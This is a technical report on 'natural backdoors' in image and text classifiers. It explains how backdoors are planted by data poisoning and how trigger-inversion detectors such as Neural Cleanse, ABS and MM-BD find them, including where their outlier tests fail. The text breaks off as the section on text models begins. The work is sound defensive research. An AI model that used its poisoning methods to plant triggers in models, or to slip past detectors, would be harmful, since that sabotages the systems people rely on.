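# Finding Natural Backdoors in Classifiers and Deciding Whether to Remove Them

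## What a natural backdoor is

A natural backdoor is a pattern that makes a classifier return one particular label for almost any input that carries it. The model learns this response during normal training on untampered data, without anyone planting it. Researchers found such patterns while looking for sabotage. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods designed to reconstruct the triggers of poisoned models also found triggers in models that no one had poisoned. Most of the terms used for natural backdoors therefore come from the study of sabotage.

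A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable coefficients called weights. A training algorithm goes through many labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right labels. Accuracy on new examples measures how often the network is right, but not which features of the input produced the right answers, so an accurate network can still have a backdoor.

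A trigger is a fixed change to an input, such as a small patch or an added word, that makes a classifier assign many different inputs to one class, the target class. A universal trigger works on inputs from every class, while a label-specific trigger works only on inputs from a single source class. The usual measure of a trigger's strength is the attack success rate, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Strictly, this rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, since the model would assign them there anyway, but not every study excludes them. The attack success rate is paired with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

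### How someone plants a backdoor

The common method is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds some altered examples to the training set and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its label to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the original label, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

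Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to some training pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". A rule linking yellow squares to speed limits lowers the loss on those pictures, so the model tends to learn it. The model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so a developer who checks only its accuracy won't notice the problem.

An attacker does not need to alter many training examples to plant a backdoor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted most of their test backdoors in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, by altering 100 training pictures from each of nine classes and relabelling them as the tenth. This changed 1.8% of the training pictures. A subtler trigger, which warps the image slightly, needed 900 altered pictures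 per class. An attacker with access to the finished model can instead edit its weights directly.

An attacker can plant a backdoor quite precisely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, built thousands of sabotaged models for detection contests. In the image rounds, its engineers put coloured polygons on traffic signs and changed the labels. They often put the same polygons on signs of other classes but kept those labels correct, so that the model would respond to the polygon only on signs of the intended source class.

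### Two backdoors that nobody planted

A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 clean models from public sources (models whose data and training nobody had tampered with) for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant. They used trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to find the smallest input change that makes a model assign most inputs to a chosen class. They found at least one trigger in every model.

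Tao and colleagues' simplest case is a VGG16 image classifier from the official PyTorch website, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of a 224-by-224 image, that made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set to one class. Only about one in a thousand of those photographs can belong to that class already, so it hardly matters whether the count includes them. For comparison, they show a patch that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model, which covered 4.6% of the image, about five times the area.

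The second case is a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews positive or negative. Tao and colleagues inserted the word "tomatoes" into the middle of a glowing review, and the model's answer changed to negative. They report that this one word flipped the model's answer on 90% of the test reviews in two collections, IMDB (25,000 reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (1,066).

The 90% figure may overstate the word's effect. The study measures a universal trigger's success over the whole test set, and about half the reviews in a two-class task are already negative, so a word with no effect would score around 50%. If the 90% was counted this way, the word flipped at least 80% of the positive reviews. The study's appendix gives only one figure for a single-word trigger, 84.78%, on an IMDB model. On any of these readings, a word with no bearing on a film's quality overrides the rest of the text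 in most positive reviews.

### A definition in four parts

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties. In slightly simplified notation, *f* is the model, *x* is an input with true label *y*, and *t* is the target class. The trigger is a function *g* that turns *x* into the altered input *g(x)*, and *H* gives the label a person would choose. The loss *L* is close to zero when two labels agree, and η, τ and γ are small tolerances.

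1. The model works: on average over all inputs, L(f(x), y) ≤ η.
2. The trigger works: on average over the inputs under attack, L(f(g(x)), t) ≤ τ.
3. One trigger serves for many inputs. This has no formula of its own; the same *g* has to do for every *x* in the second condition.
4. Human judgement stays the same: on average, L(H(g(x)), H(x)) ≤ γ.

Without the first condition, a broken model that labelled everything "cat" would count as having a backdoor, with a trigger that changes nothing. Reese and colleagues report that a similar problem arose in the TrojAI contests, where plain misclassification kept setting off the detectors because a network that consistently gets one category wrong looks much like a sabotaged one. The fourth condition allows a visible trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, because people still call the sign a stop sign.

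The third condition is weaker than it looks. Tao and colleagues also count triggers whose position and pattern vary from image to image, provided that one fixed function computes them. In a clean DenseNet-161, another image classifier, they found such a function that changed 6% of each picture and made the model classify all the test cats as birds. But an attack program that computes a new perturbation for each picture is also, mathematically, one function *g*, so it fits the formula too. In practice, the search imposes the restriction by trying only a few simple forms of *g*. A constant patch and a constant word are clear examples of natural backdoor triggers.

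The four conditions concern only the finished model and the people who look at its inputs, not the training data, the training procedure or anyone's purpose. Tao and colleagues intend this, and compare backdoors to security holes in software, which can be exploited whether they come from a saboteur or an ordinary programming mistake. "Planted" and "natural" thus describe a model's history, and two models with different histories could respond to the same patch in the same way. A detector that relies only on behaviour can therefore raise a false alarm by reporting a planted backdoor in a clean model.

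### A size limit in place of a human judge

Nobody can compute *H*, and although people could label a few hundred altered pictures by hand, doing so for every candidate trigger an optimiser tries would be impractical. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the fourth condition with a limit on the size of the change: d(g(x), x) ≤ β, where *d* is a distance and β a small bound.

The distance measure depends on the kind of trigger. For a patch, it is the number of altered pixels, and for a faint overlay, it is the largest change to any pixel. A photo filter changes nearly every pixel but leaves a cat recognisable, so pixel counts would wrongly exclude it. For filters, the distance is instead the difference in summary statistics of the image's style. For text triggers, it is usually the number of words added or replaced.

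Tao and colleagues based β, the limit on a trigger's size, on the attack literature. A trigger found in a clean model counts as valid if it is no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. This rule is reasonable for patches but not for the composite trigger, which replaces half the image with part of another picture and so has a limit of 50% of the pixels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of a planted composite trigger in which an airplane appears in a picture of a car and the model classifies the picture as "cat".

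Under that limit, the search found composite triggers in all 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. They had an average success rate of 99.95%, the highest of the eleven kinds tested; ordinary patches averaged 88.31%. Tao and colleagues find this unsurprising, since pasting in half an image from another class will very likely change the result. A person might also change the label with half the picture gone. The left half of one trigger from the search resembles part of an airplane, and it is hard to call "airplane" an error when half the picture is an airplane. The planted version is different, because nobody looking at a car and an airplane would say "cat". The success rate shows that triggers within the size limit worked, but not that people would keep the original label, so the composite results should not count as evidence that clean models are full of backdoors.

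A tighter β would rule out half-replaced images, but no limit on size accounts for meaning. Another text trigger in the study, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes the model label a scathing review positive when placed at the start. Three words is a small change, and a reader who reaches the complaints will probably still call the review negative. Yet a sentiment classifier should give these words some weight because they are praise, a reason that doesn't apply to "tomatoes".

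### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Natural backdoors are related to adversarial examples, which are better known. An adversarial example is an input with a disturbance, usually too faint to notice, computed to make the model make a mistake. The standard methods compute the disturbance for a single image. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who relies on adversarial examples has to solve an optimisation problem for each new input, while one who has a trigger only has to apply it.

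Universal adversarial perturbations are much closer to natural backdoors. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, very small perturbation can make a leading image classifier misclassify most natural images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) formally requires that the size of the perturbation *v* be below a set bound and that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a chosen share of inputs.

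That formula is an inequality, so any change of label satisfies it, even if the perturbation scatters photographs over hundreds of wrong classes. A backdoor needs f(g(x)) = t, with the same *t* for nearly all inputs. The permitted changes also differ. A universal perturbation adds a little to the pixel values and has to stay nearly invisible, though the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a distortion of 4% is often slightly perceptible. A patch can completely overwrite the few pixels it covers, and an added word cannot be made faint.

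Researchers disagree on whether universal perturbations are natural backdoors. Li and colleagues call them a kind of "natural" or "intrinsic" backdoor. Tao and colleagues keep the two separate, because universal perturbations lack a target class and allow only small changes to the input itself. The disagreement mostly disappears when a universal perturbation is optimised towards a chosen class, as some researchers have done. Such a perturbation meets all four conditions if it succeeds on most inputs, while an untargeted one does not.

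Reese and colleagues distinguish trojans, their word for planted backdoors, from adversarial examples by timing. A trojan enters the network during training, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial example later, on a finished network that nobody poisoned. A natural backdoor fits neither description well, because the network's response to the trigger forms during training, but nobody knows the trigger until someone searches the finished model for it.

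### Spurious features, artefacts and shortcuts

Clean training can produce a trigger response because clean data contain regularities of their own, and three terms for these are easy to confuse.

A spurious feature is one that correlates with a label in the data but does not make the label true. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial images by type of facility. Schoolyards often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools and may well label a base that has one as a school. An adversary who knew this could build a soccer field on a base to act as a trigger.

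A dataset artefact is a spurious feature that comes from how people collected, processed or labelled the data. The hour at which a satellite took an image could be one, since it reflects how the images were collected and not what is on the ground. Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on a public set of more than a million satellite images and compared its errors by hour. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest by about 14 standard errors. This number is inflated because they tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. The sites photographed at that hour may also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests that the classifier may rely on the hour but doesn't establish it.

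A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works on data like the training data. In the TrojAI example, a model always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Its shortcut is to treat grass, the spurious feature, as a sign of "cow". This works well as long as the cows in the images are on grass.

A shortcut is a backdoor only if adding the feature overrides the rest of the input, across many inputs and for the same target class. Grass might tip a doubtful picture towards "cow" without making the model label a bus parked on a lawn as a cow. Some natural backdoors rely on features that are not spurious. The broader term is intrinsic feature, which means any feature that the clean examples of a class share and the model uses to recognise the class, spurious or not. Wings are an intrinsic feature of airplanes, so a trigger containing wings may work because it shows the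 model a legitimate feature of the class.

### One thing under several names

Researchers have not settled on a name. The team behind the VGG16 patch called the same findings "natural backdoors" in 2022 and "inherent backdoors" in 2024. Li and colleagues use both "natural" and "intrinsic". Wang and colleagues use "natural Trojan" (another common word for a backdoor) and "natural backdoor" interchangeably. Their description also includes a cause: a clean model can learn such a response when the training data contain a strong pattern that corresponds to one label. The four-part definition does not specify a cause, which is preferable while the cause is still under investigation.

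Reese and colleagues argue for the term "natural vulnerability" because they think "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, and a brittle or spurious feature in a clean model is not evidence that an adversary has used it. This is a fair point, though they still use "natural trojans" in their report's executive summary and chapter on language models. They define a natural vulnerability as one or more input features that, when altered in a specific way, change the predicted label while the true class stays the same. This is broader than Tao and colleagues' definition because it doesn't require a target class, so an alteration that sends images to various wrong classes would count.

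Other papers use "natural" for backdoors that an attacker did plant. The subtitle of *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls its method a natural backdoor attack. The method adds reflections, like those in a window pane, to some training images, and "natural" refers to how the trigger looks. In *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020), the word means that neither a grammar checker nor human evaluators should detect the trigger.

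*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) has an even more misleading title, because its trigger objects do occur in the original photographs. Wenger and colleagues search public image collections for everyday objects that often appear next to other objects, such as a pencil on a table. They then plant a backdoor by relabelling the pictures of tables with pencils as "chair", and train a model on the result, with the pencil as trigger.

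An attacker can do the same by changing very few labels. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that changes only labels, for as little as 0.1% of the training data. Its trigger has to be a pattern that already exists in the training images. Although the images are unaltered, the backdoor counts as planted because someone tampered with the labels.

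## Searching an image classifier for triggers

Someone who suspects a natural backdoor has no known trigger and must reconstruct one from the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the trigger inversion method that most later tools modify. The method was designed to find planted backdoors, however, and its last step, which compares the classes with one another, can fail to flag a model that has many natural ones.

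### Trigger inversion in Neural Cleanse

The method needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled pictures. It describes a candidate trigger by two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ is a full-size picture that holds the trigger's colours. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original there. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and colour channel *c*, the altered picture is:

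x′(i,j,c) = (1 − m(i,j)) · x(i,j,c) + m(i,j) · Δ(i,j,c)

A pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. A real patch needs only zeros and ones, but the mask also allows values in between so that an optimiser can improve it in small steps, as it would the weights of a network.

For a chosen target class *t*, the optimiser adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise this sum over the clean pictures:

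ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is the classification loss, which is large when the model gives the altered picture some label other than *t*. The second penalizes the trigger's size, measured by |m|, the sum of all the mask values. A higher weight λ gives a smaller trigger that fails more often. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the run so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in the target class. In effect, they fix the success rate and measure how large a trigger is needed to reach it.

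The search runs once with each class as the target, so a model with ten classes yields ten triggers. An attacker wants a small trigger to avoid notice, so the trigger found for the attacker's target class should be much smaller than the others.

Inversion may recover a different trigger from the one the attacker planted. In one face-recognition model, the planted white square covered 576 pixels, and inversion returned a mask of size 171 in the same corner. In two other face-recognition models, the recovered triggers were six and eleven times smaller than the planted ones and were elsewhere in the image. The optimiser keeps the smallest trigger it finds, so if a class has a natural trigger smaller than the planted one, the search may return the natural one instead.

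### The outlier test, worked twice

To decide whether a trigger is suspiciously small, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a single extreme value barely affects. They find the median trigger size, then take the median of all the triggers' distances from it. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by this scaled figure. The method flags a class when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

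Suppose a model sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, and the searches return triggers of size 90, 95, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105, 110 and 30. The median size is 99. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 69, and their median is 4.5, or about 6.67 after scaling. The last class's trigger size is 69 away from the median, so its index is 69 / 6.67, or about 10.3, and the method flags the class.

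For a second model, the trigger sizes are 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 32, 33, 34, 35 and 36. The median is 32, and the median distance from it is 2, or about 2.97 after scaling. The smallest trigger is 4 below the median, which gives an index of about 1.35, so the method flags nothing.

Yet every class in the second model has a trigger about as small as the one the test flagged in the first. The class with a trigger of size 28 gets the same index, 1.35, as the class in the first model with a trigger of size 90. The test measures how far a class stands out from the others in the same model, which makes sense when an attacker has picked one target class. But a model can have many natural backdoors, and the test can miss them when most classes have one because no class stands out from the rest.

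In the original experiments, the test distinguished all six attacked models, which had an index above 3, from their clean counterparts, which stayed below 2. But in an attacked model that recognises 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat this as a useful warning, since a small trigger does mean that a class is easier to attack. The flags could also be due to chance. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall that far below the median. The clean version of the same model had no such class, though, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. The test therefore gives weak evidence that a flagged class is special and no evidence that the other classes lack triggers.

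### Choosing an absolute limit

A search for natural backdoors therefore needs a limit on trigger size and a minimum success rate, both set in advance and applied to each class separately. With a limit of 6% of the pixels (61 of 1,024), the first model above has one trigger and the second has ten.

Some detectors already work this way, without comparing classes. The search in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) limits how much the trigger may change the picture and how many of the network's internal features it may occupy, and reports a backdoor if the trigger's success rate exceeds 80%. It reported a backdoor in one of 20 clean models for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Tao and colleagues found a trigger in every clean model they searched, using limits copied from planted triggers. These results are compatible because the two searches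 used different limits and allowed different forms of trigger, so a count of natural backdoors means little unless the limits are reported with it.

A searcher who copies the size limit from attacks can't be accused of picking a convenient number, but attackers don't agree on one. In Tao and colleagues' ImageNet examples, a planted patch covers 4.6% of the picture and a planted trigger that moves covers 6%, while the organisers of the TrojAI contests were interested in triggers from 2% to 25%. In a small picture, a patch that covers 25% can hide the object.

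It is better to base the limit on trigger size on how people will use the model. For a traffic-sign classifier, the natural limit is the largest sticker that leaves the sign readable. Two checks show whether the limit is sensible. The first is to paste random patches of that size, and pieces cut from photographs of the target class, onto other pictures. If these alone make the model assign a large share of the pictures to the target class, the limit is too generous, and a successful trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor. The second is to have people label a few hundred pictures containing the triggers that passed. This is too much work to do for every candidate during a search, but it is manageable for the handful left at the end.

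The limit on area can determine whether a model looks vulnerable in every class or in none. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents an attack on vision transformers (a newer design of image network), ran Neural Cleanse on one of its attacked models with a fixed penalty on mask size. The optimiser found large, dense masks that sent pictures to arbitrary classes, which made the ranking by size meaningless. When the experimenters limited the mask's area, the recovered triggers stopped working.

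A limit on a trigger's area would wrongly exclude reflections as well as photo filters. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a reflection can change a large number of pixels while the picture looks much the same.

### ABS: stimulating single neurons

Neural Cleanse treats the network as a function from pictures to labels and ignores what happens inside. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, start from the individual neurons, the units inside the network that each pass on a single number, called an activation. The name stands for artificial brain stimulation, and the procedure has four steps:

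1. Run a clean picture through the network and record every neuron's activation.
2. Pick one neuron, hold the others in its layer fixed, and vary its activation over a wide range while recomputing the score of every class.
3. Look for neurons that, at some activation, strongly raise the score of one class on every picture from the other classes. Keep the ten that favour a single class most clearly over the runner-up.
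4. For each of these, search for a mask and pattern that produce the required activation, disturb the other neurons in the layer as little as possible and stay under a size limit. Then measure the success rate.

The fourth step is needed because the second sets a neuron by hand, and there may be no picture that can do the same. In most clean models, any patch that excites a neuron also excites many others, which interfere with its effect. Liu, Lee and colleagues expect a planted backdoor to depend on a neuron that a small patch can drive almost independently.

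Knowing which neuron to target makes the search much faster. ABS scanned a 1,000-class ImageNet model in 82 minutes, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. ABS also needs only one image per class.

On a clean model, ABS mostly finds patterns that work on too few pictures to matter. The best trigger for a clean ImageNet model had a success rate of 20%, and the best for a clean face-recognition model 10%. The highest rate on clean CIFAR-10 models was 80%, though only two of the 20 models with one design (VGG) reached it and most stayed below 65%. The CIFAR-10 percentages are coarse because they come from only ten pictures, one per class. The example triggers that Liu, Lee and colleagues print make the models classify pictures as "deer" and resemble antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have. They note that such a strong feature works much like a planted trigger, although nobody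 planted it. *Pick your Poison* reports a similar case, in which Neural Cleanse found a near-perfect trigger on a CIFAR-10 model for a class that nobody had poisoned. That trigger looks like an airplane.

Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown history, half of which guess a person's age group and half their gender. They limited triggers to 6% of the picture and tested them on 1,000 pictures. In one age model, a trigger sent 88.1% of the pictures to the group "25–32", while the next best result among the age models was 57%. In one gender model, a trigger sent 85.9% to "female". This second figure is much less impressive, because with only two classes many of the pictures were presumably in the target class already, and the other gender models scored between 55% and 83%. The age model is a real finding, and Liu, Lee and colleagues call it suspicious "or at least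 faulty", but a search cannot establish whether someone planted the trigger.

ABS assumes that raising one neuron's activation is enough to reveal the backdoor. If a natural trigger works by slightly changing the activation of many neurons, none of them will make the list of ten, and ABS will never search for a pattern. According to the ABS paper, the method can be extended to groups of neurons, but it would then have to try far more combinations.

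### MM-BD: maximising the class margin

Both methods so far assume that they know roughly what a trigger looks like. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, drop that assumption by not searching for a trigger at all. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest. If g_c(x) is the logit of class *c* for input *x*, MM-BD looks for the input that maximises the margin:

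g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)

The input can be any array of legal pixel values and needn't look like anything recognizable. The search needs no clean pictures. It starts from 30 random arrays for each class and keeps the largest margin it reaches.

A simple model shows why a trigger should leave a mark on this number. Let the logit of each class be a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c · x, and suppose the model classifies a clean picture *x* of class *s* with a margin of at least *a* over class *t*:

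w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ a

Now add a trigger *v* that makes the model choose *t* by at least the same margin:

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ a

Adding the two lines cancels the picture and leaves w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2a. The trigger on its own favours *t* over *s* by at least twice the margin of an ordinary picture, because it has to overcome the picture's evidence for *s* as well as produce a margin for *t*. Wang, Xiang and colleagues use this argument for planted triggers, but they need poisoning only to justify the second inequality. A natural trigger that flips pictures just as confidently also satisfies that inequality. The argument is only suggestive for a deep network, whose logits are not weighted sums of pixels.

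To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD fits a probability distribution to the margins of all the other classes. If *r* is the largest margin, *K* is the number of classes, and H₀(r) is the fitted probability that a class has a margin below *r*, then the p-value is 1 − H₀(r)^(K−1). MM-BD reports a backdoor when the p-value is below 0.05. The exponent is needed because the largest of many margins tends to be large even without a backdoor. With ten classes, the largest margin has to lie above roughly the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution.

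On a clean model, MM-BD outputs one margin per class and an artificial input that nobody could use as a trigger. An unusually large margin may point to a natural backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say that features shared by nearly all pictures of a class can create an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to tell from a planted one, and that a badly unbalanced training set can produce similar margins. Because the test again compares classes, it would miss a model in which all the margins are large. MM-BD is most useful here as a first pass that ranks the classes with little compute, so that trigger inversion can start with the highest-ranked ones.

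### One search for many kinds of trigger

Tao and colleagues kept the idea of inversion and widened what it can invert. They collected the triggers that attackers had planted in earlier studies and noticed that, for images, two formulas approximate all of them. The first covers changes to pixels:

g(x) = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ δ(x)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, except that the mask and pattern can depend on the picture. A constant mask and pattern produce an ordinary patch. If small networks compute them from the picture, the formula produces triggers that move or change shape.

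The second formula covers changes to features such as colour and texture:

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder is a ready-made network that turns a picture into abstract features, and the decoder turns features back into a picture. One layer between them, *conv*, recombines the features, and the search adjusts only that layer. The result resembles a photo filter. A poor reconstruction can change a label without any trigger, so anyone who uses this form should first check how many labels change when the pictures pass through the encoder and decoder without *conv*.

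Whichever formula applies, the search minimises the average over the pictures of:

L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (d(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β)^b

The first term rewards triggers that reach the target class *t*. The second uses *h* to convert both pictures into the form in which the search measures size, then applies the distance *d* and the size limit β from the definition of a backdoor. The constants λ and *k* are weights. The exponent *b* is greater than 1, so the penalty is small well below the limit and rises steeply above it. With an exponent of 10, for example, the penalty for a trigger at half the limit is about a thousandth of the penalty at the limit, and the penalty for a trigger 20% over the limit is about six times as large as at the limit.

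Tao and colleagues fix the trigger's size and raise its success rate, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and shrinks the trigger. They also don't compare classes. Their approach therefore suits natural backdoors better, and it would find all ten triggers in the second worked example.

They sort the triggers into four classes by the kind of limit. The table gives the average success rates for 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

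| Class | What the limit measures | Kinds of trigger and average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of altered pixels | Patch 88.31%; patch that moves (dynamic) 83.58%; pattern computed for each picture (input-aware) 57.73%; half of another picture (composite) 99.95% |
| II | Combined size of all pixel changes | Slight warping 31.50%; faint pattern made by a network (invisible) 95.53% |
| III | Largest change to any one pixel | Blended overlay 86.39%; reflection 79.72%; stripes 68.65% |
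| IV | Change in the picture's features | Photo filter 67.99%; change of style 89.78% |

### What the search found in 54 clean models

The 54 models consisted of 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers. Tao and colleagues drew the image classifiers at random to avoid favoring models that were easy to attack: 20 of the 36 ImageNet models on the official PyTorch site, and 20 of 32 CIFAR-10 models from two popular public collections. These models have 34 different designs. The search found 315 natural backdoors. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and Pixel, a newer inversion tool from the same group, found 65.

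The gap is mostly due to the kinds of trigger each tool looks for. The three older tools look for patches, so they found only patches, while Tao and colleagues' general search covers eleven kinds of image trigger as well as words. The comparison shows that someone who runs only a patch detector on a clean model will miss most of its backdoors. It gives no reason to think that the general search is five times better than Pixel at finding patches.

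The success rates in the table look higher than a typical search would give, for two reasons. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and report the best, so 88.31% is an average of the best results and a poor guide to the rate for a class picked at random. They also count the whole test set, where one CIFAR-10 picture in ten already belongs to the target class. If those pictures keep their label, 88.31% means that the patch moved 87% of the others into the target class. The same correction makes a larger difference for warping, lowering its rate from 31.50% to about 24%.

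Warping is the only kind that failed on every model, with success rates from 19% to 46%. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors of this type do not exist, and suggest that models don't learn them because such fine distortions of lines never occur in real photographs. That is plausible, but a failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. For example, they took a published method that recovers triggers from poisoned models and ran it on a clean ImageNet model, where its triggers had a success rate of only about 2%. That result alone would have suggested that the model had no natural backdoors, although patches on clean ImageNet models nearly always exceeded 80% in the general search.

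The count also depends on the minimum success rate required. In Tao and colleagues' results, patches reach 80% in 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models but 90% in only 11. Photo filters reach 80% in three models and 60% in 16. If a searcher reports the success rate at several trigger sizes instead of a single total, readers can apply their own minimum.

Class III is somewhat suspect for a different reason. Its limits, again taken from attacks, allow each pixel to change by 0.2 to 0.4, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 1. People begin to notice much smaller changes. Visible triggers are allowed, but changes this large may stop people from naming the object, so whether they still can is worth checking.

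Tao and colleagues then tried a kind of trigger that was not on their list. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies the fine detail. They searched again, this time changing the frequencies instead of the pixels. These triggers sent 89.40% of all inputs to a single class, averaged over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The changes fell mainly in the high frequencies, and they look like raindrops or ripples on the picture. Tao and colleagues call this a "zero-day" backdoor, after the software term for a security flaw that nobody knew about. The name slightly overstates the novelty, since Wang, Xiang and colleagues had already mentioned attacks that hide triggers in the frequencies. Still, the first new kind of change they tried worked on ordinary clean models, so their eleven kinds are unlikely to be a complete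 list.

### Choices that change the result

Two people can search the same model and report different things. Most of the disagreement comes from a few settings.

**Number of pictures.** An optimiser given few pictures can find a pattern that works only on those pictures. Liu, Lee and colleagues measured this effect on Neural Cleanse. For planted triggers that covered 6% of the picture, it identified about 67% of the attacked models with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and 20% with one picture per class. The rate fell because the search also found small patterns for unattacked classes that happened to fool all ten pictures. A search for natural backdoors would report these patterns as backdoors. Tao and colleagues used 100 pictures for most searches on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet. They needed thousands for triggers that change with the picture, because the search then has to fit a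 whole network.

**Held-out pictures.** The searcher can catch such accidental patterns by measuring success on pictures that were not used in the search, excluding those that belong to the target class. A hundred test pictures are enough to recognise a trigger that fails, but they leave a measured success rate of 80% uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. With a thousand, the uncertainty is about 2.5 points. Keeping the best of many candidates inflates its score, so the searcher should use one set of pictures to pick the winner and another to report its success rate.

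**Target classes.** With ten classes, there is no reason to skip any. Searching 1,000 takes much longer, so studies take samples: *DF-LoGiT* scanned 100 ImageNet classes, and Tao and colleagues five or six. If only one class in 1,000 had an exceptionally small trigger, a random sample of six would include it 0.6% of the time. Wang, Yao and colleagues found a better compromise. The ranking of classes by trigger size settles after about ten optimiser steps, so they stop every run early and finish only the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones. On the model with 1,283 faces, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. They used the random classes to estimate the normal spread of trigger sizes. In a search for natural backdoors, those classes also show what share of all classes has a trigger within the limit.

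**Source classes.** A search for universal triggers can miss one that works only on pictures of a single class. Searching every pair of source and target classes takes 90 runs for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000. Nobody does 999,000 runs, so for models with many classes, testers have to choose pairs that matter in the application, such as traffic signs that would be dangerous to confuse.

**Random restarts.** The optimiser starts from random values, which affect the pattern it finds. Liu, Lee and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 model with "airplane" as the target class and ran Neural Cleanse repeatedly. In 60% of the runs it returned something close to the rectangle, and in 40% a shape that probably represents a wing. The wing is the kind of natural trigger this search is for, and a single run would more often miss it than find it. Five runs would miss a pattern with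 a 40% chance per run about 8% of the time. Every distinct pattern that meets the limits is worth keeping, since a class can have more than one.

### What newer detectors change

Recent work on detection mostly tries to filter out natural backdoors, so its improvements should be used with care in a search for them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds a penalty to Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and other methods to steer the search away from a class's intrinsic features. Antlers and wings are intrinsic features, so a first search for natural backdoors should leave the penalty out.

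All the methods above need the model's weights, or at least its internal scores, but many models are available only as a service that returns labels. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method for such models. TRIM divides a single picture into regions and paints over one region at a time with plausible background. If the label changes, the region influenced the answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy warn that this alone does not show a backdoor, because painting over the object itself also changes the label, so they skip large regions that probably contain the main object.

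TRIM can only find a trigger that is already in the picture, so it can't replace inversion. It could help with pictures that a deployed model has misclassified. If painting over a small region corrects the label, the next step is to paste that region onto pictures of other classes and count how many the model then gives the same wrong label. TRIM can miss a trigger when a picture contains two, since the label may not change while the stronger one remains.

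## Searching text and code models for trigger words

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change slightly. The optimiser makes a pixel a little redder, checks whether the loss falls, and keeps going in the direction that helps. Words have no in-between values, so a search for trigger words has to choose among whole words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 27 trillion possible three-word triggers.

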